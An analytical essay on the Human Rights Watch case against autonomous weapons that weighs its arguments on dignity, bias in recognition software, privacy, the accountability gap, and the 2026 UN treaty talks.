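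Evidence does bear on some smaller claims. Researchers could test Birnbacher's point about dread by asking people who have lived under drones whether autonomous ones would frighten them more, and pollsters can roughly measure public conscience. On the central claim, Lim (2019) warns in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question. The best support for the claim is its consistency with judgements that most people already accept, such as the one about mandatory death sentences. By that standard, the argument is fairly strong against police robots and much weaker against machines that attack enemy troops.

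### Unequal errors

Tests can show whether a weapon would discriminate. Human rights law forbids unequal treatment on grounds such as race, sex and disability, and the laws of war similarly ban "adverse distinction". Even in an emergency, a state may not suspend rights in a way that discriminates solely on the basis of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. Disability is missing from that list, but the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities expressly applies in armed conflict.

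Human Rights Watch cites *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that tested three commercial systems for guessing people's gender from photographs. They collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by sex and skin tone, and compared the error rates. No system was wrong about lighter-skinned men more than 0.8 per cent of the time. For darker-skinned women, one system was wrong more than 20 per cent of the time and the other two more than 34 per cent.

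Docherty concludes that people of colour would run a higher risk of mistaken attack, but this doesn't follow directly. The systems in the study classified gender from clear portraits, whereas a weapon has to identify threats or fighters, perhaps with radar or a thermal camera, from above, at night and through smoke. A thermal camera records heat, so skin colour should affect it much less, though clothing, body size or a wheelchair might matter more. But with weapons, as in the study, a good average score can hide a terrible score for one group, and developers may not notice until someone tests the groups separately.

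Face matching is closer to what a weapon would do to find a named person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms. In one-to-one comparisons, many were 10 to 100 times more likely to mistake one person for another when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white. The gaps varied greatly between algorithms, and some of the most accurate algorithms had among the smallest gaps. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested whether eight pedestrian detectors meant for self-driving cars detected people at all, and found that they missed children considerably more often than adults.

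The consequences of failing to detect a child depend on what the weapon is for. A weapon that attacks people spares a child it doesn't detect, but one that attacks vehicles and holds fire when civilians are near could kill the child.

Bias can also harm groups that software usually handles well. Face-analysis software tends to work better on men than on women, but Docherty expects weapons trained on military records to mistake too many young men for fighters, because most fighters in the records are men. Removing this bias would require choosing between kinds of fairness. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 men in a district are fighters, compared with five of every 1,000 women, and software flags 90 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of civilians of either sex. The error rates are equal, yet about a third of the flagged men would be civilians, compared with more than nine in ten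 of the flagged women. To make a flag equally reliable for both, engineers would have to require stronger evidence before flagging women, and civilian men would then be more likely than civilian women to be attacked.

Disability raises a different problem, because unusual bodies and movements are rare in any data. Human Rights Watch warns that software could mistake a shiny cane for a gun, or treat a deaf person's silence as a refusal to obey. It also reports that a scholar tested a model that would have used force against someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair. The details match a test that Jutta Treviranus, a Canadian specialist in inclusive design, has described in essays and talks. The models she tested were for self-driving vehicles, and the danger was that they would hit her friend, who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. After the developers added more data about wheelchairs,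 the models made the same mistake with greater confidence.

This probably happened because nearly all the new examples showed wheelchairs moving forwards, which reinforced the wrong prediction. Examples of people moving backwards might have helped, but disabilities vary too much for developers to collect examples of every case. A weapon should not fire when its identification of a target is uncertain. The test illustrates the problem well, but it gives no error rate and involved no weapon.

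Autonomous weapons could harm some communities more than others even if they were equally accurate for everyone. The lawyer Thompson Chengeta, whom Docherty quotes, expects states to use them mostly where people of colour and Muslim communities live. At the same error rate, a community that encountered the weapons ten times as often as another would suffer about ten times as many mistaken attacks.

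### Better data and the right to privacy

Developers can measure and reduce bias. When Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the three commercial systems for a 2019 paper, all three had improved. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21 per cent to under 2 per cent, although IBM's was still about 17 per cent. Docherty argues that human operators can learn to check their own biases, but software is easier to correct in one respect, because an auditor can run it on thousands of test cases, which is impossible with a soldier.

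She accepts that more data might reduce errors, but says that collecting it could mean more surveillance of marginalised people. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) doubts that more data would help, because large datasets often reproduce noise and bias. It also warns that software designed for one setting can develop new biases in another, so a system that treated groups equally in a police trial might not do so in a war. Researchers can find bias without mass surveillance. Buolamwini and Gebru did so using public photographs of 1,270 politicians, though correcting bias may take far more data.

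Article 17 of the Covenant forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. A state that collects personal data must have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, such as national security. It must also show that the collection is necessary for that aim, proportionate to it and the least intrusive option available. Proportionality here means weighing the intrusion against its purpose, not judging how much force a weapon uses. Docherty argues that AI-based weapons would fail this test because their training, testing and use would probably require mass surveillance.

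On necessity, "A Hazard to Human Rights" says that states could probably protect themselves by less harmful means, but it does not compare any. It also questions whether developing autonomous weapons is a legitimate aim, since they would violate the other rights it discusses. This part of the privacy argument depends on the report's other objections, so it would not apply to a weapon that met them. The argument about proportionality can stand alone. The UN human rights chief reported in 2021 that blanket, indiscriminate retention of data fails the proportionality test. That would apply to a database behind a weapon, but equally to one behind software that only advises soldiers, so the objection is more to how states gather data than to autonomy.

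Few rules prevent this in practice. Privacy International points out that national data protection laws often exempt defence and national security, and that the European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption.

Some autonomous weapons can be trained with little data about people. A gun that shoots down missiles can learn from radar tracks, and a drone that attacks tanks can learn from pictures of tanks. Developers of weapons that target people could avoid taking data from the public by using simulated figures, paid actors or consenting soldiers. But Privacy International warns that what software learns in simulation transfers poorly to real conflict. Recordings of soldiers would also bring back the bias against young men, and actors and volunteers might not include people who move in unusual ways, such as someone who pushes a wheelchair backwards.

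Even with clean training data, the weapon would intrude on people's privacy when used, because it has to observe them to choose among them. The seriousness of the intrusion depends on the design. Docherty assumes that the weapon would have to keep what it collects, but one that looked only for a raised rifle could process the images on board and delete them. A weapon that targets particular people could not avoid the problem in this way, because somebody must first collect the faces, voices or phone records it uses to recognise them.

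## Accountability and the call for a treaty

When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, the family may want an explanation, compensation and, if someone was to blame, a trial, all of which the right to a remedy covers. Article 2(3) of the Covenant requires states to provide an effective remedy, and the UN Human Rights Committee takes this to include investigating serious violations and bringing the perpetrators to justice. Docherty argues that autonomous weapons would create an *accountability gap*, in which a killing is unlawful but no court could fairly hold anyone responsible. This is one of her reasons for wanting a new treaty, so her case depends partly on how much of the gap existing law already fills.

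### Commanders and operators

Docherty accepts that a court could probably convict anyone who used an autonomous weapon intending to kill unlawfully. The harder case is an unlawful killing that nobody intended or foresaw. For such killings, Human Rights Watch considers *command responsibility*, the doctrine that holds superiors responsible for their subordinates' crimes. Docherty treats the operator as the commander and the weapon as the subordinate, and finds that the doctrine fails at each step.

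To be held responsible for subordinates' crimes, a commander must have known, or had reason to know, that they were committing them or were about to. The operator of a weapon without meaningful human control often could not predict what it would do. Prediction is hardest with deep learning systems, because nobody can fully trace the steps that lead to their outputs. The commander must also have failed to prevent or punish the crime. Docherty argues that an operator cannot prevent what he cannot foresee, and that punishing a machine is pointless because it cannot suffer or lose rights.

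Docherty is right that command responsibility fits autonomous weapons badly, but it was an odd doctrine to choose. It exists because soldiers make their own choices and commit their own crimes, whereas a weapon cannot commit a crime. An operator who launches one is more like a soldier firing a gun than an officer whose troops have committed crimes. The question is then whether the operator is directly guilty, and Docherty says very little about direct guilt based on anything less than intent.

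Suppose a commander knows that a weapon sometimes mistakes tractors for military vehicles, but still sends it over farmland at harvest time. He does not want to kill farmers, but he knowingly takes the risk. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the *Galić* case that recklessness could be enough for the war crime of attacking civilians. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The two courts might therefore reach different verdicts on the same commander. States could narrow that part of the accountability gap by changing their criminal law, without banning any weapon.

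A weapon's opacity doesn't always excuse its operator. An operator who cannot understand a weapon will struggle to foresee a particular mistake, but if he knows that he can't predict its behaviour, he has a good reason not to launch it. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander "remains accountable" for the use of force. Proving a breach of that duty could be difficult, because a prosecutor would have to show what the commander knew about software that its own developers may not fully understand.

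Some cases would remain even if every court accepted recklessness. Suppose the robot outside the flats had passed thorough testing by the police, but still shot the man with the wrench because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found. There would be nobody to punish, but that is also true when an officer kills after an honest and reasonable mistake. The UN's 2005 guidelines on remedies require a prosecution only where there is sufficient evidence, so the lack of a guilty person does not by itself violate the right to a remedy. It is more worrying if an engineer skipped a test, a buyer didn't ask about it and a commander trusted the buyer, because each of them did something wrong but perhaps none did enough to be convicted.

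The state is responsible in all of these cases. Under the Covenant, it owes the family a remedy whether a person or a machine chose the target, and under the laws of war it is also responsible for what its armed forces do. Docherty mentions that states owe reparations, but her conclusion about the accountability gap concerns individuals. State responsibility can provide money and an official finding, but not the punishment that she thinks victims are owed, and a state may refuse to pay.

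### Suits against makers

Victims could also sue the companies that built the weapon. Docherty considers only American law, on the grounds that the United States is a leader in developing these weapons. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for some wrongs but not others, and courts have extended parts of the government's remaining immunity to contractors.

The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine who drowned in a crashed helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards, against the water pressure. The defence protects a manufacturer from suits over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

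These conditions are easier to meet for a hatch than for software that learns from data. A contract might require a certain accuracy on a set of test images, but that hardly specifies how the weapon should treat a man with a wrench. A court might decide that the specification was too vague or that the weapon did not meet it. The defence is therefore less certain to protect the makers of AI weapons than Docherty suggests.

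The combatant activities exception is a more serious obstacle. Under it, contractors owe no duty of reasonable care to people the military directs force against in an authorised action. A federal appeals court stated that rule in 1992, when it dismissed a suit by families of passengers on the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down. The families had sued the government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis air defence system. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996, eight years after the attack, the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, but it did not admit liability and no court held anyone responsible.

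Neither rule would obviously protect a company that sold a robot to a city's police. The combatant activities exception applies only in wartime, and the contractor defence protects decisions of the federal government. In a policing case, the family could probably sue under ordinary product liability law.

Docherty also thinks it would often be unfair to blame makers for harm they could not control. She quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who compares this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. She adds that if companies bore the liability, operators might use the weapons more freely. Her stronger objection is that, in practice, few families in a war zone could afford to sue a foreign company, and even fewer could obtain the evidence about its software.

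The accountability gap is therefore real but narrower than Docherty claims. It mainly covers killings in which no individual's fault is serious enough for a conviction, and cases in which no court is willing to hear victims of war. Her argument about foreseeability also depends on the operator lacking meaningful control, so it supports rules that require control but not a ban on well-controlled weapons just because they target people. She needs the arguments about dignity and bias to justify that ban.

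### The proposed treaty

The treaty that Human Rights Watch proposes would apply in both war and policing, and would cover every autonomous weapon. It would impose three main obligations:

- A general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. The duty concerns conduct, whatever the technology, so that it would also cover weapons that nobody has yet thought of.
- A ban on developing, producing or using autonomous weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, or that target people.
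- Rules to keep all other autonomous weapons under such control.

A gun that shoots down missiles would probably fall under the last obligation. A sentry robot that fires at people by itself would be illegal no matter how accurate it was or how closely its operators supervised it.

The ICRC also wants to ban weapons that target people. In a paper for the final session of the United Nations expert group in August 2026, ICRC (2026) recommended restricting the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A school can become a lawful target if fighters occupy it, but it is not a military objective by nature. Software might recognise a tank by its shape, but to classify a school correctly it would have to work out what people were doing inside. The restriction is more precise than anything in Docherty's outline, and it would rule out attacks that depend on some of the hardest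 judgements in war. But the ICRC proposed this in a forum on the conduct of war, and a rule about military objectives would not protect protesters from police robots.

### The case against new rules

Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions, and thought the weapons could reduce the harm done in war. He agreed that humans must control them, but said each state should decide how.

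At the same meeting, the United States delegate asked for several more years to clarify how existing law applies, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In November, the United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, NPR reported. India warned against stigmatising the technology and wanted any rules to allow legitimate research.

The case against a treaty has some merit. A treaty that fixed technical requirements in 2026 might be out of date within a few years, and guidelines are easier to revise. Existing law also forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. But existing law does not settle how much human control is enough, and Russia's position would leave each government to decide that for itself. Austria warned that the result would be a patchwork of national interpretations. If each state sets its own standard, others will find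 it hard to show that a state has broken it.

### Votes and the experts' text

The UN General Assembly passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and in 2024, by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions. Fewer states support a treaty than voted for these resolutions, which asked for governments' views and set up consultations. A state could favour those steps without wanting binding rules. In 2025 the Assembly went further and called on the parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons to finish the experts' draft "with a view to future negotiations".

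In April 2025, Human Rights Watch counted at least 129 countries in favour of a treaty. The campaign's later counts are lower. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 countries ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. That November, midway through the convention's review conference, it counted 98 backing a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). These totals measure different commitments, and not every country belongs to the convention.

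The expert group adopted its text by consensus in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said the text defines lethal autonomous weapons, requires human judgement and control, and includes measures on accountability. The group had long failed to agree on a definition, and the United States praised the one it adopted. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

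The group also made large cuts. The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records why In den Bosch removed one paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing among other things. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. ICRC (2026) had listed the paragraph among the prohibitions to keep, and Austria regretted losing it. Panama later complained that the final text also lacked practical guidance on human control and did not mention ethics. Austria blamed a few delegations that had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the result "significantly watered down".

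In den Bosch's summary refers to humanitarian law and to international law "applicable in armed conflict", but does not mention policing or human rights law. The quoted phrase could include the Covenant, which also applies in war, but it would not cover an ordinary police operation. The convention's first article, as amended in 2001, likewise excludes riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict.

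### The review conference of November 2026

Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations at the review conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the talks continued informally.

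*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account rests on what delegates told him outside closed meetings. He writes that a clear majority first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday, the protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone seemed to understand, and it then became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

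The draft mandate at about two o'clock on Saturday morning was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and a group of experts will report back in 2028.

Russia's role is clearer than that of the United States. Løvold blames both in his headline, but he attributes the last two deletions to Russia alone. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Politico report in which two European Union diplomats said that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts. Some of the treaty's supporters, including Brazil and Austria, made concessions in the last hours because they feared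 leaving with nothing. According to the same report, the decision places the instrument under humanitarian law and does not call it legally binding.

The mandate is still a small advance. The experts are now to produce an instrument, whereas their previous mandate, reproduced in United Nations (2025), was only to "consider and formulate" elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, though she acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. Any of the convention's 128 parties can still block the text in 2028 or insist that it remain voluntary.

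### Consensus or a treaty made elsewhere

The convention does not meet most of Docherty's conditions for a forum. She wants participants who share a common purpose, decisions by vote, clear and ambitious deadlines, and a place for civil society. The new mandate has a deadline, but Russia does not share the majority's purpose and can veto the outcome. It used that power in 2021, when it and other opponents stopped an earlier group of experts from submitting a report on the group's proceedings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

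Consensus has sometimes worked. In 1995, the convention's parties banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle, and Russia, China and the United States all eventually joined the ban. But the major powers expect much more from autonomous weapons than they did from blinding lasers, which few armies thought they needed.

Supporters of a treaty often cite landmines and cluster munitions as precedents. When talks under the convention produced too little, Canada led a separate process that banned antipersonnel mines in 1997, and Norway led another that banned cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The mine ban still seems to have influenced some countries that did not join. The United States hardly used antipersonnel mines after 1991, and for some years its policy limited their use to the Korean peninsula.

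The war in Ukraine has shown the limits of that influence. Russia has used both weapons heavily, and the United States has supplied both to Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the mine treaty, and Al-Monitor (2026) links their withdrawals to threats from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably come under the same pressure. It would also be harder to monitor than the ban on mines, because a remotely operated drone might become autonomous through a software update that no inspector could see from outside.

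The campaign could also lose some support if the talks move. South Africa wants negotiations on a treaty, but in September it warned against holding them outside the convention, because separate forums might deepen the divisions between states. One possible compromise is to follow the example of the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013. Governments, including the major powers, negotiated it by consensus, and when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text, the General Assembly adopted it by a vote of 154 to 3. States could likewise keep working on their text in Geneva until 2028 and take it to the General Assembly if Russia or any other state blocks it.

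The choice is difficult for weapons of war because a treaty without the military powers would not bind the armies most likely to use the weapons, and a text that all those powers accept may not restrict them much. It is easier for policing, since a government can keep autonomous weapons away from its own protesters without Russia's agreement and gains no military advantage over a rival by using them there. The convention does not cover policing, so states that want binding international rules for their police will have to make them elsewhere.
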